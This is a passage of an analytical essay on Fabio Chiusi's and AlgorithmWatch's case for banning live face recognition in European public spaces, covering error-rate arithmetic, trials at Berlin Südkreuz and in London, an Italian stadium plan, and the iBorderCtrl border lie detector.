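# Fabio Chiusi's arguments against biometric mass surveillance in Europe

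## Who Fabio Chiusi is and what he wants banned

Fabio Chiusi is an Italian journalist and a research associate at AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin-based organisation that studies automated decisions. Since 2020 he has argued for banning live face recognition in public places in Europe. This software compares the faces of passers-by with a stored set of faces in real time. Biometric data are measurements of the body or behaviour, such as a face, iris, voice or gait, that can identify a person. Police forces and border agencies want to use such data to find suspects and speed up checks. Chiusi and many digital-rights groups fear biometric mass surveillance, which the civil society campaign Reclaim Your Face defines as indiscriminate or arbitrarily targeted monitoring of people through their biometric data.

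Chiusi came to the subject as a reporter, writing about internet censorship and surveillance for Wired, L'Espresso and Repubblica. *Fabio Chiusi*, his profile page at Nexa, an internet research centre in Turin, lists him as a faculty associate there from 2014 to 2025. After a decade of technology journalism, he did research for the NGO Tactical Tech and for Polis, a media think-tank at the London School of Economics, and worked on technology policy in the Italian Chamber of Deputies. He has also written several books. Paura's *Il problema con Elon Musk e con il lungotermismo* reviews one of them, a 2023 critique of Musk's ideology whose title translates as "The man who wants to solve the future". Much of Chiusi's other work criticises a similar idea, technological solutionism, which is the belief that social problems are faults that technology can fix.

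Chiusi's main text on face recognition is *Life in the automated society*, his introduction to AlgorithmWatch's *Automating Society Report 2020*, published in October 2020. The report surveyed automated decision-making (ADM) systems in 16 European countries. AlgorithmWatch uses the term "ADM system" for software that makes or prepares decisions about people, together with the way people use it. Chiusi managed the project and edited the report with three colleagues. Face recognition had hardly figured in the 2019 edition, but Chiusi (2020) called it arguably the "most concerning development" in the new survey, with systems in schools, stadiums, airports and even casinos.

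In 2021 he led Tracing the Tracers, a year-long project monitoring the automated tools that governments and companies used against COVID-19. He is one of twelve authors of its final report, *Automating COVID responses* (2021), by Appelman, van Brakel and colleagues, and signed the executive summary and the opening chapter. His next large project was Automation on the Move, about Europe's borders, which he was managing by 2024, when he spoke at the re:publica conference in Berlin. According to AlgorithmWatch's *No Access to Border Tech*, the project examined more than 20 EU-funded research projects, including work on biometric identification and emotion recognition. Articles from the border research were still appearing in February 2026, when *The Seamless Surveillance Machine* (Chiusi, 2026) described EU plans to identify travellers while they walk or drive towards a checkpoint.

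### How face recognition works

The software first finds a face in the image, which it can do without identifying the person. A neural network then converts the face into a list of numbers called a template. Developers train the network to produce similar templates for photographs of the same person and dissimilar ones for photographs of different people. The software compares the new template with one or more stored templates and calculates a similarity score for each pair. If a score exceeds a chosen threshold, the software reports a match.

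Facial recognition cannot work without stored templates. Biometric Update's *Germany considers allowing face biometric web searches by police* reported that even a search of the open internet needs a database of faces that someone has collected and converted beforehand, because there is no workable way to compare one face with millions of web images on the fly. For surveillance, the database is usually a watchlist of faces that the system compares with those of passers-by.

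No threshold perfectly separates right matches from wrong ones. Two pictures of the same woman may score low because she has aged or turned her head, while pictures of two strangers may score high because they look alike. Image quality also matters a good deal. The Zagreb researcher Matija Kontak told AlgorithmWatch, for Chiusi's 2026 article, that border officers still complain that they need travellers to face the camera directly in good light. People crossing a station concourse don't reliably face the camera, and the light may be poor.

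Raising the threshold therefore reduces false positives, alarms that wrongly match a person to someone on the watchlist, but makes the system miss more of the people it is meant to find. A longer watchlist also produces more false positives, because the software compares every passer-by with every entry. If the chance of a false match in a single comparison is *f* and the list has *N* entries, the chance that an innocent passer-by triggers an alarm is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*N*, or roughly *N* × *f* when that product is small. This formula treats the comparisons as independent, which is a simplification.

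Suppose a hypothetical system compares each passer-by with a watchlist of 1,000 faces, and each comparison has a one-in-a-million chance of a false match. About one innocent person in 1,000 will trigger an alarm, so 100,000 passers-by will produce about 100 false alarms. If the crowd includes ten wanted people and the system catches nine, fewer than one alarm in ten is correct. If the operator raises the threshold until the false-match chance falls to one in ten million, false alarms drop to about ten, but the system might catch only six of the wanted people. Which setting is better depends on how much harm is done by missing a suspect and by wrongly stopping someone, which can't be decided on engineering grounds alone.

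Real error rates can be much higher than in this example. AlgorithmWatch's *Show Your Face and AI Tells Who You Are* reports that in a trial at Berlin's Südkreuz station, the system wrongly flagged around one person in 200, or 600 people a day.

### Four uses of biometric data

Verification is a one-to-one comparison, such as a phone checking the face in front of it against the template saved on the device. Identification is a one-to-many comparison, in which software searches a database to establish who someone is. The AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, defines identification in Article 3 as establishing a person's identity by comparing their biometric data with the data of individuals "stored in a database". Lawmakers excluded verification from the rules on remote identification because, according to Recital 17, an explanatory clause of the Act, verification systems are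 "likely to have a minor impact" on fundamental rights compared with remote identification systems.

The other two uses, categorisation and emotion recognition, don't require identifying anyone. Categorisation sorts people into groups, such as by age or sex, from measurements of their bodies. Emotion recognition software is said to infer feelings or intentions, including deceit, from faces, voices or movements. The Act's definition, which Bird & Bird's *What is an Emotion Recognition System under the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act* reproduces, also covers "emotions or intentions". iBorderCtrl, an EU-funded border project that Chiusi has investigated, counts as emotion recognition. A law against identifying people in public would still allow the use of cameras to guess the mood or ethnicity of everyone who passes, as long as nobody was matched to a database, so campaigners who object to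 those uses have to ask for more than a ban on identification.

"Remote biometric identification" is a central term in the European debate. It means identifying people at a distance, without their active involvement, by comparing their biometric data with a database. This can happen live ("real-time" in the AI Act), as the camera captures the images, or retrospectively ("post"), on recorded material. AlgorithmWatch complains that nobody has defined how much time must pass before identification counts as retrospective, whether a minute or a day. The complaint is only partly fair. Under Recital 17, a live system is one that works without "a significant delay", and operators may not escape the rules by adding a minor one, so a police force would gain nothing by waiting two minutes. But the recital contains no figure, and a force that waits until the evening could plausibly argue that its search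 was retrospective.

### Three test cases

At a passport gate, the traveller puts a passport on the reader and looks into a camera, and the gate compares the live face with the photograph in the document. This comparison is called verification. A false match lets an impostor through, and a missed match sends an honest traveller to the desk. Even if each gate is rarely wrong, errors add up when millions of people cross a border, as Kontak pointed out to AlgorithmWatch. If the border authority also searches a database for the traveller's face to find out who they are, that is identification, but it isn't remote, because the traveller has stopped and looked into the camera. The systems in Chiusi's 2026 article would remove the step that keeps today's gates outside the definition of remote identification.

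A club might use a camera at the stadium entrance to compare every arriving fan with a list of banned supporters. This is identification, but the European Commission's AI Act service desk gives almost exactly this example as one that is not remote, on the ground that fans "actively step in front of" the system to get in. If the club used the same camera and list to scan the stands or the street outside, the use would be remote, because the fans would no longer be taking part. The Commission's distinction is clear enough to apply, but its idea of participation is weak. A supporter with a ticket has no other way in, and the system checks the faces of thousands of people who are not suspected of anything. AlgorithmWatch counts sports facilities among the public places where biometric identification amounts to mass surveillance, so a ban on its terms could well cover the entrance camera too.

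After the protests against the 2017 G20 summit in Hamburg, police ran face recognition software on images of the events. The database covered 100,000 people who had been in the city, according to a report on biometric surveillance commissioned by Greens/EFA (2021), a group in the European Parliament. This was retrospective remote identification, because nobody in the footage took part in the search and the matching came long after the filming. The European Commission applies the same definition to a comparable case, in which a picture from a surveillance camera is matched against an indexed database of internet images. Greens/EFA's researchers wanted both live and retrospective identification prohibited. They considered the distinction irrelevant to fundamental rights and thought later searches potentially more harmful, because investigators can pool material from many sources.

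### What the demands cover

Chiusi's own statement on a ban is narrower and more tentative than the later campaign on the issue. Near the end of the 2020 introduction, he argued that Europeans should be free to ask whether some technologies are compatible with democracy at all. He wrote that it "might be the case" that certain technologies should be "banned altogether" instead of promoted in a race for AI leadership, and he named one, live face recognition in public spaces. Taken literally, that covers cameras scanning faces live in the street but not the Hamburg search, verification, categorisation or emotion recognition. Despite his tentative wording, he accused the EU in the same text of a "lack of political courage" for dropping the idea of even a moratorium on live face recognition in public places.

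In the unsigned recommendations that follow the introduction, AlgorithmWatch demanded that the EU ban "public uses of face recognition that might amount to mass surveillance" "until further notice". This demand is broader than Chiusi's sentence because it does not mention live use and could also cover recorded footage, but the time limit makes it weaker. Greens/EFA's researchers distinguish between people who want a moratorium, because the risks are still unknown, and people who want a ban, because they think enough is already known to rule the technology out. A ban "until further notice" does not fit neatly into either category. When Chiusi presented the findings to journalists in November 2020, the slides for Chiusi (2020), *Automating Society 2020*, included the demand for a ban without the time limit.

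By 2021 the organisation, too, had dropped the limit from its recommendations. In the unsigned part of the COVID-19 report, Appelman and colleagues called for a complete ban on biometric recognition in publicly accessible space "that amounts to mass surveillance", even during a public health emergency. The new wording covered irises, voices and gaits as well as faces, but it replaced "might amount" with "amounts", which, read literally, requires more proof.

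How much these formulas prohibit depends on what counts as mass surveillance. AlgorithmWatch argues in its explainer on biometric recognition that any use in publicly accessible places counts, because the system has to process the face of everyone who walks past to find the people it is looking for. On that reading, a demand that looks conditional is close to a general ban on identifying people in public. A police chief might instead call a camera that looks for five named murderers for one afternoon a targeted measure, and that reading would allow many deployments. The 2020 recommendation does not specify which reading is meant.

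AlgorithmWatch's more recent texts are clearer. In June 2025, the organisation and other groups launched a petition for a full ban on face recognition in public spaces in the EU, which accompanied its article *Biometric anti-queer hostility in Hungary* (2025). That October, AlgorithmWatch's *Face recognition as a Trojan horse* (2025), which names no author, called the use of AI for remote biometric identification of individuals "always disproportionate". Proportionality is the legal test of whether a measure's benefit justifies the harm it does to people's rights, so "always" means that no court order or short watchlist could make the measure acceptable. The text covers both live and retrospective searches, and it counts platforms such as Instagram as public places. It does not cover phone unlocking or ordinary passport gates. This is the widest of the demands, but it is AlgorithmWatch's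 position, and Chiusi has not signed it.

Chiusi does not oppose automation in general. In the 2020 introduction he rejected the idea that all ADM systems are "inherently bad" and named some that he considered useful. VioGén, which has assessed the risk of further domestic violence in Spain since 2007, was "far from perfect" but had in his view helped to protect many women. He also cited a Portuguese system that reportedly cut medical prescription fraud by 80% in a year. In his signed chapter for Appelman and colleagues, he wrote that automated systems had saved lives in the pandemic, citing the British algorithm QCOVID. It identified 1.7 million people at high risk whom the health authorities had previously missed. Some 820,000 of them then received priority for vaccination.

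His evidence for these successes is uneven. The Portuguese figure is second-hand, and the claim that a similar Slovenian tool is useful against tax fraud comes from the tax authorities who run it. He doesn't accept that kind of assurance from the sellers of face recognition. He concedes that judging any of these systems properly would take far more data than their operators release. But the examples show where he draws the line, because all of the systems work on case files, prescriptions, tax returns or medical records, and none scans the faces of people in the street.

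## The case for banning face recognition in public places

Chiusi has never set out his case as a formal argument. But the 2020 introduction and an article he wrote for the same report contain six claims that build towards a ban:

1. Face recognition is spreading fast in Europe.
2. Authorities start using it before the law allows it and before anyone has shown that it works.
3. Secrecy stops outsiders from checking it.
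4. Its mistakes fall more heavily on some groups than on others.
5. The more people encounter it, the more normal constant watching becomes.
6. Technological solutionism leads officials to skip the question of whether to use a system at all.

If these claims hold, nobody can count on oversight to catch abuses in time, and a ban looks like the safer course.

### Spread, law and secrecy

Chiusi bases his claim that face recognition spread rapidly on a comparison of two editions of AlgorithmWatch's survey. The comparison is rough, because the survey covered 12 countries in 2019 and 16 in 2020, so some of the growth may come from looking in more places. In June 2020, a separate count by his colleague Kayser-Bril, *At least 11 police forces use face recognition in the EU*, found that police used it in at least 11 of the 25 member states he reviewed, with plans in eight more. They used it mostly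 in criminal investigations, such as the case of a car thief in Lyon. A year later, Greens/EFA's researchers still described European deployments as "primarily experimental and localised". The claim of rapid spread is solid for face recognition in general but weaker for live scanning in the street, the only use Chiusi suggested banning.

Chiusi gives two examples of police using face recognition before the law allowed it. Police in Slovenia used it for five years before it became legal, and a Belgian police system was still "partially active" after the oversight body had ordered a temporary stop. According to Greens/EFA's researchers, who seem to be describing the same Belgian system, Brussels airport acquired four cameras with face recognition software in 2017 without the oversight body's knowledge, and the head of the federal police defended them by comparing them to number-plate readers.

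Chiusi acknowledges that regulators have stopped other systems. Portugal's data protection authority refused to approve police video surveillance in two towns, and France's authority ruled against face recognition in high schools. But he doubts that such interventions are enough. Poland's ombudsperson questioned software that rewarded bank employees for smiling, but a further pilot went ahead. These examples show that oversight is unreliable, though they don't show that it never works.

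Chiusi argues that secrecy does harm even when a system is good, because it prevents anyone from gathering the evidence needed to judge it. Finnish and Croatian police told Kayser-Bril that the names of their suppliers were classified, and a Lithuanian spokesperson would not say whether the police used the technology. Critics could reply that publishing such information would end the secrecy without a ban. The German government and London's police, for example, have released figures on false alarms that are detailed enough to test AlgorithmWatch's claims.

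### The Italian stadium plan

Chiusi's most detailed case is a plan to fight racism in Italian football. *In Italy, an appetite for face recognition in football stadiums* (Chiusi, 2020) reconstructs the plan from public statements and Chiusi's own enquiries. Supporters of several clubs had been racially abusing the Brescia striker Mario Balotelli. In February 2020 the sports minister, Vincenzo Spadafora, announced that the government would introduce "new technologies" in stadiums to spot racist supporters in real time.

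Spadafora did not name the technologies, but Luigi De Siervo, chief executive of the top league, and Gabriele Gravina, president of the football federation, both spoke of face recognition. Gravina had also suggested sound sensors of a kind that anti-terrorism units used. The sensors would locate the source of a chant, and the cameras would identify the person. He admitted that the sensors could pick up private conversations in the stands. He also wanted clubs that installed suitable equipment to escape liability for their supporters' behaviour, which would have given every club a reason to buy it.

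De Siervo hinted that the stadiums would get the system the police already had, S.A.R.I., short for "automated image recognition system" in Italian. It can compare a suspect's photograph with police databases and scan live video. In June 2019 S.A.R.I. was being tested at the stadium in Udine, before the final of the European under-21 championship, to see whether it could keep out banned supporters. Chiusi could not find out how well it worked. The club Udinese referred him to the developer, Reco 3.26, which never replied. The league and the federation didn't answer either, and the ministry confirmed only that it was working on "a series of tools".

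The minister would have learned little about his own plan even from a successful trial in Udine, because a gate check needs only a list of banned supporters. To identify someone who shouts abuse for the first time, the system needs a database that already includes that person. A measure against a few racists would therefore have required biometric data on almost everyone in the stadium. Chiusi does not make this point, but it strengthens his case.

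The plan's supporters could point to Naples, where a club activated 190 face recognition cameras in September 2019. A month later, video surveillance helped identify 32 fans, who were each fined €500 for breaking stadium rules. It is unclear from Chiusi's account whether this required face recognition or whether ordinary footage would have been enough.

Antonello Soro, then president of Italy's data protection authority, told Chiusi that talks about the live function had been only preliminary, mainly because there was no adequate legal framework. In 2021 the authority issued an opinion against it. According to AlgorithmWatch's *No face recognition at the Olimpico stadium in Rome for Euro 2020*, the authority found that the live system had no legal basis and "leads to a form of mass surveillance". The owner of Rome's Olimpico stadium promised there would be no face recognition at that summer's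 matches, and Italy later adopted a moratorium. The regulator did its job, but only after the Udine trial, and the pandemic, which closed the stadiums in March 2020, had also helped.

### How many alarms are right?

AlgorithmWatch's main evidence of inaccuracy is the trial at Berlin's Südkreuz station, where the system raised one false alarm per 200 people, or 600 a day, which implies 120,000 passers-by a day. If ten of them are wanted and the system recognises eight, only 8 of its 608 alarms are right, or about 1.3%. In general, if *W* wanted people and *N* others pass, and the system flags a share *h* of the wanted people and *f* of the others, the share of alarms that are right is *hW* / (*hW* + *fN*). Cutting *f* to one in 10,000 leaves about 12 false alarms and raises that share to 40%. Most alarms are still wrong because innocent people outnumber wanted ones by about 12,000 to one.

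The official figures support AlgorithmWatch's rate but not its daily total. They come from the German government's reply to Left Party MPs, Deutscher Bundestag's *Ergebnisse des Pilotprojekts zur biometrischen Gesichtserkennung am Bahnhof Berlin Südkreuz* (2018). In the periods that officials checked, the software produced 4,397 false alarms among some 930,000 people in the first half of the trial, or one in 212, and 6,760 among some 2,010,000 in the second half, or one in 297. The total of 600 a day is an estimate by the MPs, who applied a higher rate from the police's final report, 0.67%, to an assumed 90,000 station users. About 106,000 people used the station each day, but the test cameras filmed only about 26,000 of them. At the measured rates, that means roughly 90 to 120 false alarms a day. A larger installation could produce far more. According to the MPs, the federal police projected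 1,020 a day for a system with 15 cameras.

AlgorithmWatch also writes that wrongly flagged people "are subjected to unpleasant checks". That may happen in real use, but the "wanted" people at Südkreuz were volunteers, and a match had no legal consequences.

The trial also included a setting that produced almost no false alarms. The police tested software from three companies. When an alarm from any one of them counted, the system found over 80% of the volunteers in the second half of the trial, with a false-alarm rate of 0.34%. When all three had to agree, the rate fell to 0.00018%, about one false alarm every three weeks for the 26,000 people filmed each day, and the system still found around two thirds of the volunteers. The MPs suspected that the second half was too easy because the stored pictures came from the station's own cameras, but the government disagreed.

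Face recognition has become much more accurate in the field since then, according to figures from London. In a 2018 test there, only two of 104 matches were right, according to Kayser-Bril. Deployment records cited by South West Londoner show a false alert rate of 87.5% in 2020 and 0.56% in 2025. The Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of live facial recognition* reports 12 false alerts from more than three million faces in a year, or one in 250,000. The table applies these rates to the same 120,000 passers-by and ten wanted people.

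| System | Chance of a false alarm | False alarms a day | Wanted people found | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Südkreuz, AlgorithmWatch's rate | 1 in 200 | 600 | 8 (assumed) | 1.3% |
| Hypothetical better system | 1 in 10,000 | 12 | 8 (assumed) | 40% |
| London, recent rate | 1 in 250,000 | 0.5 | 8 (assumed) | 94% |
| Südkreuz, all three programs agree | about 1 in 560,000 | 0.2 | 6 or 7 | 97% |

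Counting false alerts doesn't measure how many wanted people walked past unnoticed, so the eight in London's row is only a guess. Even so, Chiusi's 2020 remark about "mounting evidence" of inaccuracy no longer fits the best current systems. Anyone who argues for a ban mainly from Südkreuz is relying on eight-year-old figures.

### Do the cameras help the police?

The Metropolitan Police credit live face recognition with more than 2,100 arrests in all. Their *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) reports 962 arrests in the year to September 2025, over a quarter of them of people involved in violence against women and girls. These are the police's own figures, but they are too large to dismiss and are the best objection to any claim that the technology simply doesn't work.

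The results vary a lot by place. In the London borough of Croydon, police fixed cameras to lampposts and buildings for six months from October 2025 and made 173 arrests in 24 operations. Biometric Update's *Met Police tout arrests, crime drop from permanent LFR camera pilot* also reports that crime in the area was 10.5% lower than in the same period a year earlier, although a before-and-after comparison of one area can't show that the cameras caused the drop. Liang's (2026) *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* reports that London's rail police spent £320,000 and scanned more than 500,000 faces, with one false match and no arrests directly from the technology. One false match in that many scans is very accurate by the usual measure of false alarms, but the system was still a waste of money.

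### Whose faces the software gets wrong

In his stadium article, Chiusi notes the irony that Italy wanted to fight racism with a technology whose own racist errors were becoming better known. Much of the early evidence of these errors was American. Greens/EFA's researchers cite a 2018 study by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, who tested software that guesses a person's sex and found error rates up to 34 percentage points higher for darker-skinned women than for lighter-skinned men. IBM and Microsoft then improved their products. Because matching faces to a watchlist is a different task, the study is only indirect evidence about it.

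The evidence from London is more direct but limited. BBC News' *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts* reports that eight of the ten people the system wrongly flagged in the year to September 2025 were black. Ten cases are too few to measure a disparity, and the police choose which neighbourhoods to scan. There is no evidence from Südkreuz. When the MPs asked how the volunteers and errors broke down by skin colour, the government gave no numbers and said the police could not inspect the algorithms because they were trade secrets. That reply supports Chiusi's complaint about secrecy better than anything in his introduction.

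Greater accuracy reduces the number of people of every colour who are harmed, but the ratio between groups can stay the same. It also doesn't guarantee that officers will correct the remaining errors. The German government assured the MPs that an officer could spot a false match by comparing the pictures, and that the person would then face no further consequences. The trial never tested this. In London, officers held Shaun Thompson for 30 minutes after a false match, demanded his fingerprints and threatened him with arrest, although he had shown them several identity documents.

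### Getting used to being watched

In *Tracing The Tracers 2021 report*, Chiusi (2021) extended his claim about normalisation to the pandemic. He wrote that the project's "single, most worrying" finding was the use of COVID-19 as an excuse to entrench surveillance. His chapter in Appelman and colleagues' full report describes a quarantine app in South Australia that checked users' faces and locations three times a day. Authorities in the Indian city of Nagpur decided to use face recognition on 3,800 street cameras to catch patients who left home. Gyms in Denmark combined face recognition at the door with a check of customers' COVID status.

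Chiusi himself says that most of the extreme cases came from outside Europe. They also show that authorities adopted more surveillance, not that people came to accept it. Students in several countries protested against software that watched them through their webcams during exams, and the University of Illinois decided to stop using one such product. Südkreuz also fits his argument poorly. Germany's interior minister declared that "broad implementation is now possible", according to DW's *German controversy over video surveillance* (2019), yet no German station adopted the system, which Chiusi credits to activists.

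His prediction fits London better. The police there moved from vans to fixed cameras in Croydon and planned to put more in the West End and Soho by the end of 2026, according to SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026). In November, Big Brother Watch (2026), a civil liberties group, objected to a trial of handheld face scanners by 100 officers. Each step made the next one easier to propose. But the police would say that the arrests have persuaded Londoners, and we can't tell from the expansion alone whether people are convinced or merely used to the technology.

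### What better accuracy leaves standing

Even software that never made a mistake would have to compare everyone in view with the watchlist, as AlgorithmWatch (2023) explains in a German policy brief. In Croydon, more than 470,000 people passed the cameras, about 2,700 for every arrest. If cameras become common, police could reconstruct where someone went and whom they met over months. AlgorithmWatch (2025) warns that people might then stay away from demonstrations or stop talking to journalists, though it cites no measurements of this effect. Better software makes the problem worse because it can follow a person more reliably.

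The Südkreuz software only compared faces with a test database and did not establish the identity of every passer-by, so the German government argued in response that it was little more intrusive than ordinary video surveillance. This is a fair point about a system that immediately deletes the data of everyone who doesn't match. But that protection depends on who is on the list and what the operator deletes, and the operator can change both without changing the cameras. Campaigners worry about lists used for purposes such as identifying participants in Budapest's Pride march, as Hungary planned to do.

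### Conditions, a moratorium or a ban

A strict law could limit these choices by requiring a court order, reserving live searches for the most serious crimes, and forcing police to delete data and publish results. *Polizeiliche Gesichtserkennung*, a German legal analysis, sets out the constitutional, human-rights and European requirements that a law on police use would have to meet. But Chiusi argued in 2020 that authorities often ignore such rules. Spain and France already had laws on algorithmic transparency, but public bodies rarely disclosed much.

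Authorities can ignore a ban too, as the Belgian case shows, which weakens this answer. But a ban is easier to enforce, because anyone who discovers a live system has found a violation, whereas checking compliance with conditions requires access to the watchlist and the records. Conditions can also remain in dispute for a long time. In London, a court has upheld the police's use of face recognition, but Zoë Garbett, a Green politician, still argued in the London Assembly's *New report by Zoë Garbett AM urges immediate pause* (2026) that it lacks clear legal authority.

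Solutionism can lead people to skip the question of whether to use face recognition at all. London's police chief, Mark Rowley, told reporters that policing "will fail if it is not allowed to keep pace with criminals" through technology, according to Digital Journal's *London police to extend use of live facial recognition, drones* (2026). On that view, people need only discuss how to use the cameras. Chiusi is right to object, but his objection shows only that a society should ask whether it wants them, and Londoners could decide that they do after considering the arrests.

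Most of Chiusi's premises support a temporary ban better than a permanent one. Parliaments can pass missing laws, police can publish their results, and London's false alerts have already become rare. The risk of face recognition becoming normal is a reason to act early, since permission may be hard to withdraw, but a moratorium would also prevent that. Only the loss of anonymity supports a permanent ban, because it happens even when the system works as intended. Chiusi touched on this in 2020 when he warned of "pervasive mass surveillance", but he spent far more of the text on fixable failures.

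A Greens/EFA study divided the European debate of 2021 into four positions. Some politicians promoted the technology, including Christian Estrosi, then mayor of Nice. The European Commission and many technology companies supported it with safeguards. The European Parliament had asked the Commission to consider a moratorium. The EU's data protection supervisor and a large coalition of NGOs wanted an outright ban. Chiusi's tentative call for a ban puts him in the last group, though most of his reasons are the ones given for a moratorium. His complaint that the EU had dropped even a moratorium suggests that he would have accepted one as a first step.

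## Emotion recognition and biometric checks at EU borders

Face recognition software can misidentify someone, but there is always a right answer, which a passport or fingerprints can usually confirm. Emotion recognition also assumes that people's faces show their feelings and intentions reliably enough for software to detect them. If that assumption is false, better cameras won't help, and emotion recognition may never achieve the gains in accuracy that have weakened one argument against face recognition.

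Chiusi's first example, in 2020, was fairly mild. The Polish bank PKO BP had tried out Quantum CX, a system that counted smiles, in several branches. Mileszyk and Tarkowski (2020) explain in *Poland* that employees could exchange their smiles for prizes, while customers' smiles earned money for charity. Participation was voluntary, and if employees chose the strictest privacy setting, the manager saw only the branch's total. The ombudsperson still asked the chief labour inspector to investigate, citing labour and data protection law.

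Smiles are easy to detect, and the software may well have counted them correctly. But a count of smiles doesn't show how anyone feels, as Szewczyk (2023) points out in *New Dimensions of Emotional Labour*. The company's chief executive, Bartosz Rychlicki, didn't mind if the smiles were fake at first. He thought people who forced themselves to smile would eventually become friendlier, much as people become runners by forcing themselves to run. The company suspended its operations during the pandemic, when masks became compulsory.

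### How iBorderCtrl worked

iBorderCtrl drew a much bolder conclusion from faces, and a mistake could have cost a traveller far more than a prize. The project ran from September 2016 to August 2019, and the EU paid its entire budget of €4.5 million. The 13 partners included Manchester Metropolitan University, where researchers had developed the lie detector, and border authorities from several countries. AlgorithmWatch's *iBorderCtrl* describes the system in detail. It is an unsigned entry in the database of Automation on the Move, the project Chiusi led.

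The system was designed to work in five steps:

1. Before the journey, the traveller registers online and uploads a passport, a visa and proof of funds.
2. An animated border guard, adapted to the traveller's gender, ethnicity and language, asks questions through a webcam. It can act sceptical if an answer seems wrong.
3. Software scores the traveller's facial movements for signs of deceit.
4. The system combines this score with the other information into a risk score and sends the traveller a QR code.
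5. At the border, a human guard scans the code, checks the traveller's documents, face, fingerprints and palm veins, and decides whether to let the traveller in or look more closely.

Sánchez-Monedero and Dencik (2019), in *The politics of deceptive borders*, reconstructed the third step from the developers' publications. The software divided the video into one-second segments and described each with 38 numbers, most of them for movements and changes such as a blink of the left eye or a reddening face. A neural network then scored each segment as more or less deceptive, and the score for the whole answer was the average of its segment scores.

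To train the network, the developers filmed 32 people in a laboratory, of whom 22 were men and 22 were white Europeans. Each person answered 13 questions. Those assigned to lie received a false identity and packed a simulated forbidden item in a suitcase, such as soap powder in place of drugs. In tests on people who weren't in the training data, the network correctly classified 74% of the deceptive cases and 76% of the truthful ones.

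The lie-detection software is far too inaccurate for screening crowds. If 10,000 people take the interview and 100 of them lie, it catches 74 liars but also flags about 2,400 honest travellers, so only 3% of its warnings are right. It would flag about one honest traveller in four, while the software at Südkreuz wrongly flagged at most about one passer-by in 200. Sánchez-Monedero and Dencik also concluded from a statistical analysis that the lie detector was very unlikely to work in practice.

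The system was supposed to shorten queues, and it would hardly do so if guards had to take a quarter of honest travellers aside. If guards ignored most of the warnings instead, the lie detector would be of little use. This problem remains even if, as the project's defenders could reply, a warning only leads to a closer check and a human makes the decision.

### Can a face reveal a lie?

The psychologists Kristina Suchotzki and Matthias Gamer used iBorderCtrl as a warning in their 2024 paper *Detecting deception with artificial intelligence*. They argue that decades of research have failed to find any cue, or combination of cues, that is unique to lying, and that no theory convincingly predicts one. According to the University of Würzburg's *Warning from the Scientific Community* (2024), they also object that many of the algorithms reach their results in ways nobody can see, and that small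 or unrepresentative data can bias the algorithms.

In passages that AlgorithmWatch quotes, Suchotzki and Gamer note that the developers had published tests on fewer than 40 people, most of them white Europeans. The pair found no sign of a larger, independent test before the EU paid to try the system at real borders.

People are generally poor at spotting lies, so the developers can argue that machines might notice what humans miss. Wasiq Khan, who worked on such a system for an EU project, told Communications of the ACM's *Detecting Deception* that the clues in speech, faces and gestures "cannot be observed by humans easily". He may be right, and a system that demonstrably worked might not need an agreed theory behind it. Minkin and Brandner (2024), in *Borderline decisions*, accept this point but find the evidence of accuracy too weak. They compare the detector's accuracy of roughly 75%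 with 54% for untrained people and 77% for trained parole officers. The comparison is loose because the figures come from different experiments, but it gives no reason to think the software would outperform a well-trained guard.

The suitcase experiment also lacked the pressure of a real border. The developers assumed that liars show stress or mental effort, but a volunteer hiding soap powder has little to fear, while an honest refugee whose future depends on the interview may be terrified. Even a high score in the laboratory would therefore not show that the software could tell a frightened person from a lying one. Research in this field is in real danger of reviving pseudoscience. *The reanimation of pseudoscience in machine learning and its ethical repercussions* discusses a lie-detection study whose researchers treated high accuracy on four participants as evidence that faces reveal deception.

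Suchotzki and Gamer don't oppose the research itself. They want controlled experiments, large and diverse data sets, and validation on independent data before any real use. They also see a big difference between screening everyone at an airport and questioning one suspect about a particular crime, where investigators can rule out more alternative explanations for the person's behaviour.

The border trials in Hungary, Greece and Latvia might have provided better evidence. The consortium reported "very interesting and promising results", but the details are still not public. In 2020 Chiusi credited the Greek group Homo Digitalis with showing that no real traveller took part in the Greek trial. If so, that trial could not have shown how the detector performs on people for whom the result has real consequences.

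### TRESSPASS

The idea continued after iBorderCtrl in TRESSPASS, which ran from 2018 to 2021. According to the project list on AlgorithmWatch's *Automation on the Move*, TRESSPASS drew on iBorderCtrl's results and had a budget of €9.3 million, twice that of iBorderCtrl. One part of TRESSPASS analysed videos of interviews for movements such as smiling, blinking and leaning. The developers hypothesised that these could indicate "insincerity or nervousness" and so affect a traveller's risk level. Akkerman (2026) reports in *Border Labs* that the wider system also included live analysis of behaviour on surveillance video and searches of social media.

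Nervousness is probably easier to detect than lying, but it is a worse reason for suspicion. Many honest people are nervous at a border, especially if they have fled the police in another country.

### What the information requests produced

Chiusi's team tried to find out how the EU had dealt with such problems. They asked the Research Executive Agency, which manages the grants, for the iBorderCtrl documents, using the exact wording of an earlier request by Patrick Breyer, a German member of the European Parliament. The agency released parts of seven more reports. In these and the documents Breyer had already obtained, it had blacked out much of the discussion of ethics, including sections on stigmatisation and "compliance with legal obligations". It had blacked out almost all of one report, which dealt with the ethics of false positives among other things. It left the technical description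 of the software platform almost fully legible, although this would presumably have been more useful to a competitor than a discussion of stigma.

The most extreme example is NESTOR, a border surveillance project that combined unmanned vehicles with AI and social media analysis. Chiusi writes in *The Automated Fortress Europe* that its grant agreement contained 169 consecutive blacked-out pages, while his 2024 article *The Automation of Fortress Europe* gives the number as 170. NESTOR produced 88 documents, of which 40 were not meant for the public, and Chiusi's team could request only ten.

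The agency often has a plausible reason for secrecy. When it withheld most of the grant agreement for SEAGUARD, a maritime surveillance project, its director argued that "hostile actors" could use the details to evade detection. That would justify hiding a sensor's position or range. But Chiusi (2025) found in *Border Surveillance on the Move to Enforce Restrictive Measures* that the agency had removed even headlines and the project's list of critical risks.

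Outsiders can't easily check the ethics reviews either. Chiusi (2024) recounts in *Automating EU Borders, Broken Checks and Balances* that the agency refused to name the reviewers of ROBORDER, a project on unmanned patrol vehicles. It eventually released the method for evaluating the system's performance, which it had first withheld on security grounds. In its unsigned policy brief, AlgorithmWatch reports that reviewers rejected only one border security proposal on ethical grounds across two EU research programmes, because of possible military uses. They may have forced changes to other proposals, but so much is blacked out that it is hard to know.

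### The Breyer case

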